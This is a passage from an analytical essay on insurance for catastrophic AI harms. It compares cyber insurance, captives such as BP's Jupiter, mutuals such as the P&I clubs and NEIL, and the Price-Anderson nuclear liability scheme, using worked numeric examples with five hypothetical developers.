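These cases show that insurers can promote safety, but not how much of the improvement was due to them. Better roads and medicine also reduced road deaths, and Trout credits insurers with only part of the fall. Studies of particular insurance programmes are more informative. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. Trout also reviews studies of pollution insurance, which suggest that cover sometimes increased small, frequent spills but reduced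 catastrophic ones, such as large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

The pollution results fit Trout's theory well. But storage tanks are numerous and leak often enough for insurers to learn the causes, while AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Trout calls this review of the empirical research cursory and says a fuller one is still needed.

### What happened with cyber insurance

The main evidence against relying on insurers comes from cybersecurity. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Many people in government and industry expected insurers to use claims to learn which precautions worked, then offer discounts to companies that took them.

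The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, find that it did little to strengthen security. Companies did not report most incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires about customers' precautions. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a customer could spend more on security without getting a lower premium.

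Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI, because a model's safety is even harder to assess than a computer network's, and insurers competing for a growing market will be reluctant to pay for the expertise. A June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, provides some evidence for this. It concluded that outsiders cannot properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to some of them and public tests are no longer hard enough for the best ones. Insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

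Trout agrees that cyber insurers performed poorly for years but thinks they have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of using an annual questionnaire, and they largely agree on a few required precautions, including multi-factor authentication. They have also priced the risk well overall. In 2017, the year of two major worldwide attacks, American cyber insurers' losses were about 32% of their premiums.

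Losses rose sharply a few years later. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute the rise to a wave of ransomware that insurers failed to predict, while Trout considers it a side effect of the pandemic. Either way, insurers were surprised and raised premiums in response.

If premiums are based only on a company's size, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size, so the premium gives a developer no reason to run the $50 million programme. But the premium rises with the number of customers, so it acts like a tax on scale and makes rapid expansion more expensive. Trout thinks this could slow the race between developers even if insurers never learn which of them is safest.

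Cyber insurance meets few of Trout's conditions. Insurers compete to sell it to huge numbers of companies, mostly with low limits, and they usually exclude the worst catastrophes. A single insurer covering five developers for billions of dollars each could afford to inspect them much more closely, but it would still need some way other than claims to tell whether a precaution had made a rare disaster less likely. CSIS blames the failure in cyber insurance on the lack of reliable verification and shared incident data, and wants governments to help build both for AI before the market matures.

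### Why cover depends on liability law

Everything so far assumes that a developer must pay for the harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets, but a court might not hold it liable. If the chance of being held liable is q, the programme saves a developer that can pay the full $20 billion only q × $100 million a year, so it is worth running to the developer only if q is at least 50%. Even a trillion-dollar developer would not run the programme if it put its chance of being held liable at 40%.

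Insurance cannot fix this, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If developers face a 40% chance of liability, expected claims are 40% of the expected harm, and a premium based on those claims falls too little to justify the programme. Developers do not need liability cover for harm that nobody has to pay for. Comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), posted by the Institute for Law & AI, criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability.

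Lawmakers have done little to clarify AI developers' liability. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for certain harms. A law the state passed a year later requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but it does not focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although the EU had already extended its product liability rules to software. CSIS reports that British law mostly treats AI as a service rather than a product, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence, and nobody yet knows what standard of care the courts will apply.

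A negligence rule makes a developer liable only if it fails to take reasonable care. If everyone knew the standard, the rule could work well against a judgment-proof developer. If courts decided that reasonable care meant running the $50 million programme, a developer that ran it would owe nothing after an accident. One able to pay $5 billion would then save its entire expected liability of $50 million a year, instead of half, so the programme would break even at $5 billion of assets rather than $10 billion. But Shavell found that even under a clear standard, companies with few enough assets would be careless, while those with more would take proper care, and neither group would buy liability insurance. Victims of a careful developer would therefore receive nothing from the developer or an insurer, and victims of a careless one could recover only what it was able to pay.

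An unclear legal standard creates some demand for cover, because even a careful company might lose in court. It also makes insurers less willing to sell cover, since they have to predict legal decisions as well as accidents, and gives insurers a reason to spend on lawyers rather than safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less able to prevent the next attack.

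For these reasons Trout favours strict liability for AI catastrophes, under which a developer would pay for harm it caused even if it had not been careless. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses and wider use of punitive damages. Strict liability would leave less to argue about in court, so insurers would gain more from preventing accidents than from contesting claims. Victims would still have to show that the developer's system caused the harm.

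Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover for their injuries. If developers also insured those injuries, consumers would pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices, which could cost them more than the extra safety was worth. This objection to strict liability is serious for everyday AI errors but weaker for a rare catastrophe, because most of the victims might never have bought anything from the developer, and their own insurers might have excluded the loss.

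## Captives: insuring through a company the developer owns

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance can set up its own insurance company, called a captive, and buy a policy from it. A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Several developers could instead share one captive, which would then work much like a mutual. Oil and gas companies pioneered captives about fifty years ago to cover oil spills and other disasters that were hard to insure, according to Naik (2026) in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*. There are now more than 6,000 captives worldwide, which write about $240 billion of premiums.

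### How a captive pays a claim

Suppose one of the five imaginary developers wants a captive to pay the first $1 billion of any liability claim. It registers a subsidiary in a place that licenses captives, such as Vermont or Guernsey, and puts in enough capital to satisfy the insurance regulator there. The captive issues the developer a policy, collects a premium each year, and invests the money as a reserve against claims. If the policy covers more than $1 billion, the captive can buy reinsurance for the excess. After an accident, the captive pays the claims and the reinsurers reimburse it for their share.

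A 1% yearly chance of losing the whole $1 billion justifies a premium of $10 million a year. With investments earning 4%, premiums alone would take about 41 years to build up $1 billion in the captive, and the chance of an accident before then is about one in three. The developer would therefore have to put in most of the money at the start. If that capital cost it 7.4% a year, as reinsurers' capital does, the captive would cost $74 million a year, which is more than the $50 million safety programme.

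Most captives are far smaller. A consultant told Insurance Times in 2010 that few stood to lose more than $100 million in total. Captives owned by energy and drug companies typically passed catastrophe losses above the first $100 million or $200 million to reinsurers.

### What the parent gains

Reinsurers sell mainly to insurers, so a captive lets its parent deal with them directly and avoid another insurer's markup. Trout adds that the parent gets a policy written to fit its business, files fewer forms with regulators and shares less information. A frontier developer might value the last benefit most, because it would not have to show an outside underwriter how it tests its models.

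The parent also keeps the premiums within the group and can reinvest them. Naik reports that the roughly 150 American captives rated by AM Best saved more than $8 billion over five years. Part of the gain can come from tax, because an American company can normally deduct an insurance premium from its taxable income but not money it sets aside for a future accident. Premiums paid to a captive are deductible only if the arrangement really shifts and spreads risk, which is hard to show when the captive's only customer is its parent.

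Over time, a captive builds a record of its parent's claims. This record helps reinsurers price frequent, small losses, but it would not help them price a catastrophe that had never happened.

A captive appeals to an AI developer mainly because it can write cover that nobody else sells, since it needs only its owner's consent. The chemical company ICI used its captive this way during the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. Alan Fleming, ICI's risk manager at the time, told Insurance Times that the captive kept offering as much cover as ICI could finance, then tried to buy reinsurance on top.

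But a captive cannot move risk out of the group. The parent owns it, so a $1 billion claim costs the parent's shareholders $1 billion whether the parent or the captive pays. Risk leaves the group only when an outsider, such as a reinsurer or the buyer of a catastrophe bond, takes it on. Trout cites a 2020 report that Google's parent, Alphabet, turned to catastrophe bonds for its earthquake risk.

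### OpenAI and other technology companies

OpenAI's interest in a captive became public in October 2025, in the same *Financial Times* story that reported its disputed $300 million of cover. Two people told the newspaper that OpenAI had considered "self-insurance", meaning setting aside investors' money for claims, and one of them said it had discussed a captive. The difference matters to claimants because money set aside in a company's own accounts remains available to its managers and all its creditors, while a captive's reserves belong to a separate, regulated insurer.

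The story concerned copyright claims and a wrongful death suit rather than a catastrophe. Dey notes that OpenAI did not immediately comment, and no later report shows that the company went ahead. Anthropic was already self-insuring in the simpler sense, by putting its own funds towards its copyright settlement.

Larger technology companies have used captives for years. Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, which summarises the same story, lists Microsoft, Meta and Google among the companies that used captives for cyber and social media liabilities. It also warns that one large claim can drain an underfunded captive.

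The newest AI-related captives mostly cover buildings. Michael Serricchio, who runs the broker Marsh's captive business in the United States and Canada, told Naik in September 2026 to expect "explosive growth" in captives for data centres. Marsh profits from that growth, and Serricchio would not name any companies. *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (International Business Times, 2026) also suggested that the largest cloud companies might start to bypass traditional insurers. Serricchio thinks some liability risk will end up in these captives "inadvertently", but a fund sized for fires and tornadoes may be far too small for a liability catastrophe.

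### BP's captive and the Deepwater Horizon spill

BP's captive, Jupiter, faced a loss about three times as large as the one in the example. In the 1990s BP had stopped buying outside insurance wherever it could. Its insurance manager, Chris Perrott, saw no point in passing risk to "a company that is smaller than we are", according to *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance*. Perrott gave three reasons: BP had a good loss record, it could absorb the cost of any event, and its many risks were unrelated. Few AI developers could give the third reason, since most of their income depends on a few closely related models.

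On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The policy from BP's captive, Jupiter, had a limit of $700 million and no reinsurance. Milliman's *Deepwater Horizon torrent of oil flood of insurance issues* reports that Jupiter reserved the full amount, but Insurance Insider's *BP doubles captive loss limit after $590mn Deepwater hit* puts its actual loss at $590 million. By the end of 2017 the spill had cost BP $65.8 billion before tax, according to its annual report, and Jupiter had covered about 1% of that.

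BP's shareholders paid most of the rest. BP's *2010 Results and investor presentation* (2011) reports that the company suspended its dividend for three quarters, committed $20 billion to a trust fund for claims and began selling $30 billion of assets. Other companies involved in the well contributed through settlements, which helped produce a $4.1 billion credit in BP's accounts for the last quarter of 2011. Taxpayers bore a share too. Claims Journal (2016) reports that BP expected tax deductions to reduce its bill, then estimated at $61.6 billion, by $17.6 billion to $44 billion.

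The victims' compensation therefore depended on BP's wealth, and hardly at all on Jupiter. BP could afford to pay. By its own measure of profit, it lost $4.9 billion in 2010 and made $23.9 billion in 2011. BP also continued to insure through Jupiter, whose retention per event had reached $1.5 billion by April 2011, up from $500 million in 2008, according to AM Best figures reported in Insurance Journal (2011).

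Alphabet or Microsoft could probably pay for a $20 billion AI accident in much the same way. A younger developer would find it harder to raise money by selling assets, as BP did. Trout pointed out in 2025 that such companies' assets were mostly algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Algorithms and brands are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

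### What a captive does to spending on safety

For a developer that can pay only $5 billion, halving the 1% risk of a $20 billion loss saves $25 million a year, half of what the safety programme costs. If the developer moves $1 billion of its $5 billion into a captive, then after an accident the captive pays $1 billion, the developer pays $4 billion, and $15 billion of harm goes unpaid, as it would have without the captive. The owners still lose $5 billion, so the programme still saves them only $25 million a year. The captive could halve its premium to reward the programme, but that would only move money between two companies with the same owners.

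The saving rises only if new money stands behind the captive:

| Arrangement | Captive pays | Reinsurers pay | Developer's other assets pay | Unpaid harm | Yearly saving from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No captive | – | – | $5 billion | $15 billion | $25 million |
| Captive holding $1 billion of the developer's money | $1 billion | – | $4 billion | $15 billion | $25 million |
| Same captive with $4 billion of reinsurance | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $11 billion | $45 million |
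| Same captive with $5 billion more from shareholders | $6 billion | – | $4 billion | $10 billion | $50 million |

With reinsurance, the extra $20 million comes from a lower premium, so the developer gets it only if the premium follows risk.

In the last row, the programme reaches its break-even point without any outside insurer. A captive that large works like a law requiring the developer to hold $10 billion in assets. Even a $1 billion captive could help a little if the developer would otherwise have spent the money on something that became worthless in the crisis. In that case, the owners would have had only $4 billion to lose without the captive, and adding it would raise the saving from $20 million to $25 million.

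### Whether a captive should satisfy an insurance mandate

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers and would not let them meet the requirement with a policy from a pure captive. The largest companies already own captives and would use them if allowed. Trout argues that this would lose most of the benefit of a mandate, because a captive shares its parent's interests and would do little or nothing to correct for the race for market share, the neglect of shared safety research or the founders' overconfidence. Excluding pure captives would send business to outside insurers, a market in which Trout's employer, AIUC, competes.

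Ratings would not restrain a captive much either. An ordinary insurer needs a good rating to attract customers, but a captive's only customer is its owner, which can tell it to take more risk and ignore the downgrade. Regulators would still enforce minimum solvency rules. Trout also worries that if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones would have trouble finding cover, which would weaken competition.

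People who work with captives, by contrast, argue that a large retention keeps an owner careful. Steven Chirico of AM Best told Insurance Times that a company with a captive is betting that it will have no loss and will "pay for it severely" if it does, whereas a buyer of commercial insurance gets something for its premium only when a loss happens. Separate reserves can also outlast the owner. Fleming recalled that, after Robert Maxwell's business empire collapsed, the captive was about the only part that stayed solvent.

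Suppose the developer with $5 billion causes the $20 billion loss and also owes $20 billion to its computing suppliers. If victims and suppliers share its assets in proportion to their claims, the victims receive $2.5 billion without a captive. If $1 billion of the $5 billion is in a captive that pays only victims, they receive about $2.9 billion. The extra money comes out of the suppliers' share. Victims receive it only if the captive has invested in something other than its parent's shares or debt, which would lose their value in the same crisis.

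The case for captives therefore holds for losses up to $1 billion, because money is set aside for victims and the owner pays for the whole loss. Between $1 billion and $5 billion, the owner still pays for every extra dollar of harm, but it would do so without a captive too, and victims must compete with other creditors. Above $5 billion, the owner has nothing left to lose, so retention cannot make it more careful, and Trout's objection is decisive. Fleming, who defends captives, also says a captive should not expose itself to catastrophe risk even if its parent does.

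Trout's objection applies even to a trillion-dollar developer that could pay for the whole loss, because retaining risk makes owners careful only about dangers they take seriously. BP retained nearly all of its risk and still had the spill, though one accident cannot show whether outside insurers would have prevented it. Years before the spill, a Marsh director told Coppack that some people valued insurance for the discipline it brings to managing risk, even at very large energy companies. Marsh sells insurance, so it had an interest in that view.

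A mandate could accept a captive for the first $1 billion and require outside cover above that. Lawmakers would also have to check whether the outside insurer passed the risk back to the developer. When law or a contract requires BP to hold a policy, BP sometimes buys one from an independent insurer, which then reinsures the risk with a BP company. A developer could do the same with a highly rated insurer and its own captive, and would formally comply while its owners still bore the loss.

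## Mutual insurers owned by the developers together

A captive leaves the cost of an accident with the shareholders of the developer that caused it. If the five imaginary developers insured one another instead, a $20 billion accident at one would cost each of them $4 billion. They could do this through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

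### How a mutual works

A mutual's members are its only owners. They elect a board, which decides what to cover and on what terms, and they hire professional managers to set prices, inspect members and handle claims. When contributions exceed claims, the members get the surplus back or pay less the next year. They have to make up any shortfall.

A new member must meet entry conditions, which may include an inspection, and then pay contributions that depend on its size and risk. West P&I, a mutual for shipowners, collects its contributions for 2026/27 in four equal instalments. To avoid an underwriting loss, it raised every member's rate by 5% and planned further increases for members with poor claims records.

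After a large loss, a mutual can call on its members for more money (a retrospective premium). This lets members put in less capital beforehand, but the mutual then depends on their being able to pay after a disaster. Some members might also try to leave before the call comes. West P&I therefore charges departing members a "release call", 15% for 2026/27, that frees them from later calls. A mutual can buy reinsurance for losses larger than its members want to share.

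Because members pay for each other's accidents, they have good reason to keep careless companies out. A mutual can raise a careless member's contributions, suspend its cover or expel it. Expulsion is a serious threat to a shipowner because many countries require ships to carry liability insurance. An expelled AI developer could keep operating without insurance unless its customers, lenders or the law required it.

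According to Trout, scholars agree that mutuals suffer less from moral hazard than investor-owned insurers and are better at preventing losses. Members know more about each other's business than an outsider does, and they can press one another not to cut corners. Trout adds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. Those cases are all successes, though, so they don't show how often mutuals fail.

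### The shipowners' clubs

Shipowners' protection and indemnity clubs are a useful precedent because they cover third-party liability. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces them to an 1854 British law that exposed shipowners to large new claims for injuries and damaged property. Marine insurers did not want the risk, partly because they had too little data to price it. Shipowners formed the first club in 1855, and the clubs later began to share their largest claims. Twelve clubs now belong to the International Group, which covers more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

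The table shows how the clubs divide a single claim in 2026/27, using figures from the UK P&I Club and from Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through a shared pool |
| $100 million to $750 million | Reinsurers, first layer |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Reinsurers, second layer |
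| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers, third layer |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a joint "overspill" policy |

The clubs also place some of the risk with Hydra, a captive they own together. If a claim exceeds all the reinsurance, they can call on shipowners for more money. Afroze puts the ultimate limit at about $9 billion for the previous year, when the reinsurance stopped at $3.1 billion.

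On a $2 billion claim, the shipowner's club would pay $10 million, the pool $90 million and the reinsurance layers $1.9 billion. The clubs can share the largest claims only because reinsurers, with well over a century of shipping claims behind them, will take 95% of them. AI developers would have much more trouble finding reinsurers. A $20 billion AI accident would also cost about six times the most that the clubs' reinsurance pays, and more than twice Afroze's ultimate limit.

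An accident at one company raises costs for the others. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26* reports that the clubs paid more for reinsurance on every category of vessel after a container ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. An active hurricane season contributed to the increase. The cost is not shared equally, because the rate for each category reflects that category's own claims, according to Skuld's *Renewal Update II policy year 2026/27* (2025), a circular from another club.

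The clubs' reinsurers are more cautious about events that could hit many ships at once. One claim does not use up the cover for the next, except for malicious cyberattacks, COVID-19 and other pandemics, according to Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27* (2025). The UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25* (2025) explains that the second and third layers cover those risks on an aggregate basis, so all the year's claims draw on the same limited sum. A collision usually involves one or two ships, while malware could disable hundreds. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly cause many losses at once.

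### Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited

American nuclear plant owners formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It covers their own losses from plant damage and the resulting outages, while a separate statutory scheme covers harm to the public. NEIL insures essentially all nuclear plant property in the United States and keeps enough financial strength to pay two losses at its full policy limit, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*.

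Even this mutual's assets would be small compared with a catastrophic AI loss. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* lists total assets of $5.32 billion, about a quarter of the $20 billion in the example. AM Best considers two full-limit losses unlikely but warns that they would put NEIL under financial stress. It still rates NEIL "excellent" and raised its outlook for the insurer to positive in June 2026.

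After Three Mile Island, the plant owners also set out to protect their shared reputation. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a peer-review body that inspects plants, grades operators, recommends improvements, does research and spreads good practice. NEIL insures only INPO members, so an owner that left INPO could lose its property insurance. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to decide whether to accept a plant and how much to charge.

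INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but that has not always been enough. Trout describes a case in which INPO gave the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, damaging information about a plant owner, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. The regulator can revoke a plant's licence, which neither INPO nor NEIL can do. Some scholars argue that the industry polices itself only because it expects stricter regulation if it stops.

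A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did, which spared the industry further embarrassment but kept the public from learning more.

Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten while output per plant has risen, and gives insurers much of the credit. But regulators also became stricter after the 1979 accident, and the accident itself frightened operators into changing their habits. The fall in incidents is therefore not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from NEIL's prices, INPO's inspections or federal rules.

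A comparison with American Nuclear Insurers, which sells plant owners liability cover on behalf of conventional insurers, is not much more conclusive. That insurer was already covering the Three Mile Island plant when the accident happened. Trout takes this as some evidence that mutuals handle an industry's shared problems better, but admits that nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without it. NEIL also had the advantage of starting just after a disaster, when every owner could see the danger. US law had made the owners share liability for one another's accidents since 1975, but they did not form a mutual until after Three Mile Island.

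### Proposals for AI mutuals

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposed a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, which employs Trout and might hope to sell standards, audits and risk models to such a mutual.

The mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that lawsuits do little to help developers learn from accidents, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft. Experts rarely get to investigate what went wrong and what the company could have done differently. A mutual could make such an investigation a condition of paying a claim.

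In Trout's earlier work, premiums would depend on each member's risk and on how much it used and sold its models. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual temporarily, as nuclear companies have done, because hardly anyone outside the developers can assess frontier models. Trout would require each developer to carry at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong rating, such as an A from AM Best. A mutual that had to keep its rating would find it harder to give in to members who wanted lower premiums.

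Trout expects a mutual to cost developers less than outside insurance. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover above $500 million would probably be unavailable. If the true chance of a loss were 1% a year, the premium would be six to ten times the expected loss. A mutual could return any excess premium to its members, although it would still have to pay for capital.

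If the developers refused to cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, through which outside insurers would have to offer the cover together. Premiums would be higher than in a mutual, and Trout expects less spending on prevention.

Lawmakers could also encourage a mutual indirectly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers share any damages that one of them could not pay. The developers would then have a financial reason to monitor each other, and might form a mutual to protect themselves. Many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals, even though they compete for clients and could buy insurance elsewhere.

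Afroze's paper, from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposes separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies above a certain size that sell or use AI systems would have to join. An employer would have to join if its AI made more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would pay according to a public formula that rewarded safety practices, such as bias audits and human oversight. A pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed a problem. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or had broken the pool's rules.

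Afroze suggests that each pool pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools share the part from $50 million to $500 million, and reinsurers cover the rest. A $20 billion accident would leave $19.5 billion to reinsurers. Sharing between sectors would do little good if a flaw in one popular model caused losses in all three. The design is much better suited to losses from a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants than to a frontier catastrophe. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also gives an industry pool only the recurring, non-catastrophic losses and leaves the extreme ones to federal reinsurance.

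### Five developers in one mutual

Suppose the five developers form a mutual that charges them all the same amount, and each can pay its $4 billion share of an accident. One of them considers the $50 million programme that would halve its own 1% risk. The programme would cut the group's expected losses by $100 million a year, but the developer paying for it would save only a fifth of that, $20 million. An uninsured developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents would run the programme, but a member of the mutual would lose money by doing so.

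The table shows one member's yearly cost, including its share of expected losses and the programme if it runs it.

| Who runs the programme | This member's yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $200 million |
| This member alone | $230 million |
| The other four | $120 million |
| All five | $150 million |

A member saves $30 million by skipping the programme, whatever the others do. But each member would be $50 million better off if all five ran it than if none did. The members would therefore gain from a rule making the programme a condition of cover, provided they could check that everyone obeyed it.

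Charging members according to their risk would also work. If contributions depended entirely on each member's own expected loss, a developer that ran the programme would save the full $100 million. Partial risk rating could be enough. If a share k of each contribution depends on the member's own risk and the rest is split equally, the programme saves the member $20 million plus k × $80 million, which reaches $50 million when k is 37.5%. Even a fairly crude measure of risk could therefore make the programme worthwhile, as long as running the programme lowered the measured risk.

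Both solutions assume that the members can pay the whole loss. Five developers with $5 billion each could do so once, from their combined $25 billion. But they would probably join only if they had to, because membership would raise each one's expected yearly cost from $50 million to $200 million, or to $150 million if everyone ran the programme.

The mutual would also have to decide when to collect the money. If each member contributed its $200 million share of expected losses every year and the fund earned 4%, building up $20 billion would take about 15 years, and an accident before then is slightly more likely than not. Members could instead put in $4 billion each at the start, but at a 7.4% cost of capital, this would cost each of them about $300 million a year. Collecting the money after an accident avoids this cost, but each developer would then have to find $4 billion just when the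 catastrophe had frightened investors away from the industry.

### Whether rivals could make it work

Five members is very few for an insurer. If accidents were independent, each member would have to pay in about 4.9% of years, compared with a 1% chance of having its own accident, but each payment would be only a fifth of the loss. With 20 members, each would pay $1 billion per accident. But if they contributed equally, a member would also keep only a twentieth of what it saved through its own care, or $5 million from the programme. Close inspection is also easier with fewer members.

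A failure shared by all the developers is a more serious problem. If one flaw caused a $20 billion accident at each of the five, each would owe a fifth of the $100 billion total, which equals its own loss, so the mutual would not have spread any of the losses. If each had only $5 billion, three-quarters of the harm would go unpaid. Trout accepts that pooling does not work well for catastrophes, and instead argues for insuring them on the grounds that insurance can help prevent them.

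A mutual might still be justified as a way to fund shared research. Suppose a research programme costing $300 million a year could halve the chance of the shared flaw, and each of the five developers could pay for its own accident. The research would save each developer $100 million a year, so none would fund it alone. Together they would save $500 million, so a mutual could collect $60 million from each to fund it. This would make the catastrophe less likely but would not add any money to pay for it.

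To set prices and standards, the mutual would need to know about unreleased models, test results and security measures that developers keep from one another. Nuclear plant owners had less to hide, since most were utilities with regional monopolies. The shipowners' clubs partly solve this problem by having professional managers handle individual members' affairs while the owners on the board set general policy. Using borrowed engineers would be harder, because they would eventually return to a competitor. Developers have shown some willingness to cooperate. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but in 2025 Trout thought it was still very far from being an AI version of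 INPO.

Competitors that agree on prices and safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts American insurers from much of that law. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer and would need good safety reasons to expel one. A court might also doubt that a rule delaying a model's release counts as insurance business. Trout thinks the government could promise not to challenge the project, while Afroze wants a statute giving mutual pools qualified immunity. A statute would protect members better, since a later administration could withdraw a promise.

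Giving rivals a say over each other's plans could itself improve safety. Suppose each of the five developers has built the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they all decide alone, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If three of the five have to agree, the chance of release falls below 1%. Philosophers call the problem with separate decisions the unilateralist's curse. Trout suggests that a mutual, whose members vote for its board, is about as close as competing companies could get to voting on one another's behaviour. Voting would help much less if all five relied on the same faulty test.

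The members might also go easy on one another. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that auditors are more honest when they work for an insurer that will have to pay for accidents. In a mutual, the members would pay. If five members held equal shares, four would bear 80% of the cost of the fifth's carelessness, which gives them a reason to be strict. But each member will face the same inspectors and so may prefer them to be lenient, and all five may underestimate the same danger.

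Negligence law could even reward low standards, because courts often judge whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If none of the five ran the $50 million programme, a victim would struggle to prove that skipping it was negligent, and the mutual might owe nothing. Victims could more easily sue a member for neglecting the programme if the mutual had made it standard. Trout acknowledges that an insurer covering a whole industry might therefore avoid research that would raise the standard, and sees this as another reason for strict liability.

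Outside reinsurers could provide a further check. If they covered losses above $20 billion, they would have their own money at stake and could refuse to renew the cover of a mutual whose inspections were lax. The shipowners' clubs already depend on outside reinsurers in this way, but an AI mutual would first have to find some.

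## Nuclear liability: payments collected from the industry after an accident

Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has required the owners of American nuclear reactors to share the cost of one another's accidents by paying into a common fund, but only after an accident. Like the extra payments a mutual insurer can demand from its members, these charges avoid the cost of holding idle capital but may come due when the companies are short of money.

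Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and to attract private companies, which were staying out of the industry for fear of enormous claims. At first, plant owners bought $60 million of liability cover, all that insurers would sell them, and the government promised another $500 million of taxpayers' money. An amendment in 1975 began to replace the government's share with charges on the industry. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, those charges and private insurance came to more than $560 million, which effectively ended the federal promise for large reactors, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

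### Who pays after a reactor accident

The table uses July 2025 figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Damage to the public from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers, under the policy for that site |
| $500 million to about $15.5 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor |
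| About $15.5 billion to $16.3 billion | The same owners, through a surcharge of up to 5% |
| Above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

American Nuclear Insurers sells all the private cover. An average site paid $1.5 million for it in 2025, or 0.3% of the limit. Trout estimates that catastrophe cover for a frontier developer would cost 6% to 10% of the limit, at least twenty times the nuclear rate. Part of the difference may arise because the nuclear policy's $500 million limit applies to the whole life of a site, not to each year.

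Damage above $500 million triggers the retrospective premiums. Every owner pays the same amount per reactor, regardless of how safe the reactor is or where the accident happened. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). This cap protects the owners' finances but limits the industry's payments to about $2.3 billion a year, so raising the full amount would take more than six years. Once payments pass 15% of the fund, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims are paid first.

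The $16.3 billion is also a cap on liability. If an accident did $50 billion of damage, the industry would owe nothing for the other $33.7 billion, and victims would have to turn to Congress. The act sets a goal of "full and prompt compensation" and a procedure for Congress to consider it, but does not specify where the money would come from. Under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, governments provide part of the coverage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from member states together.

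### One party liable for everything

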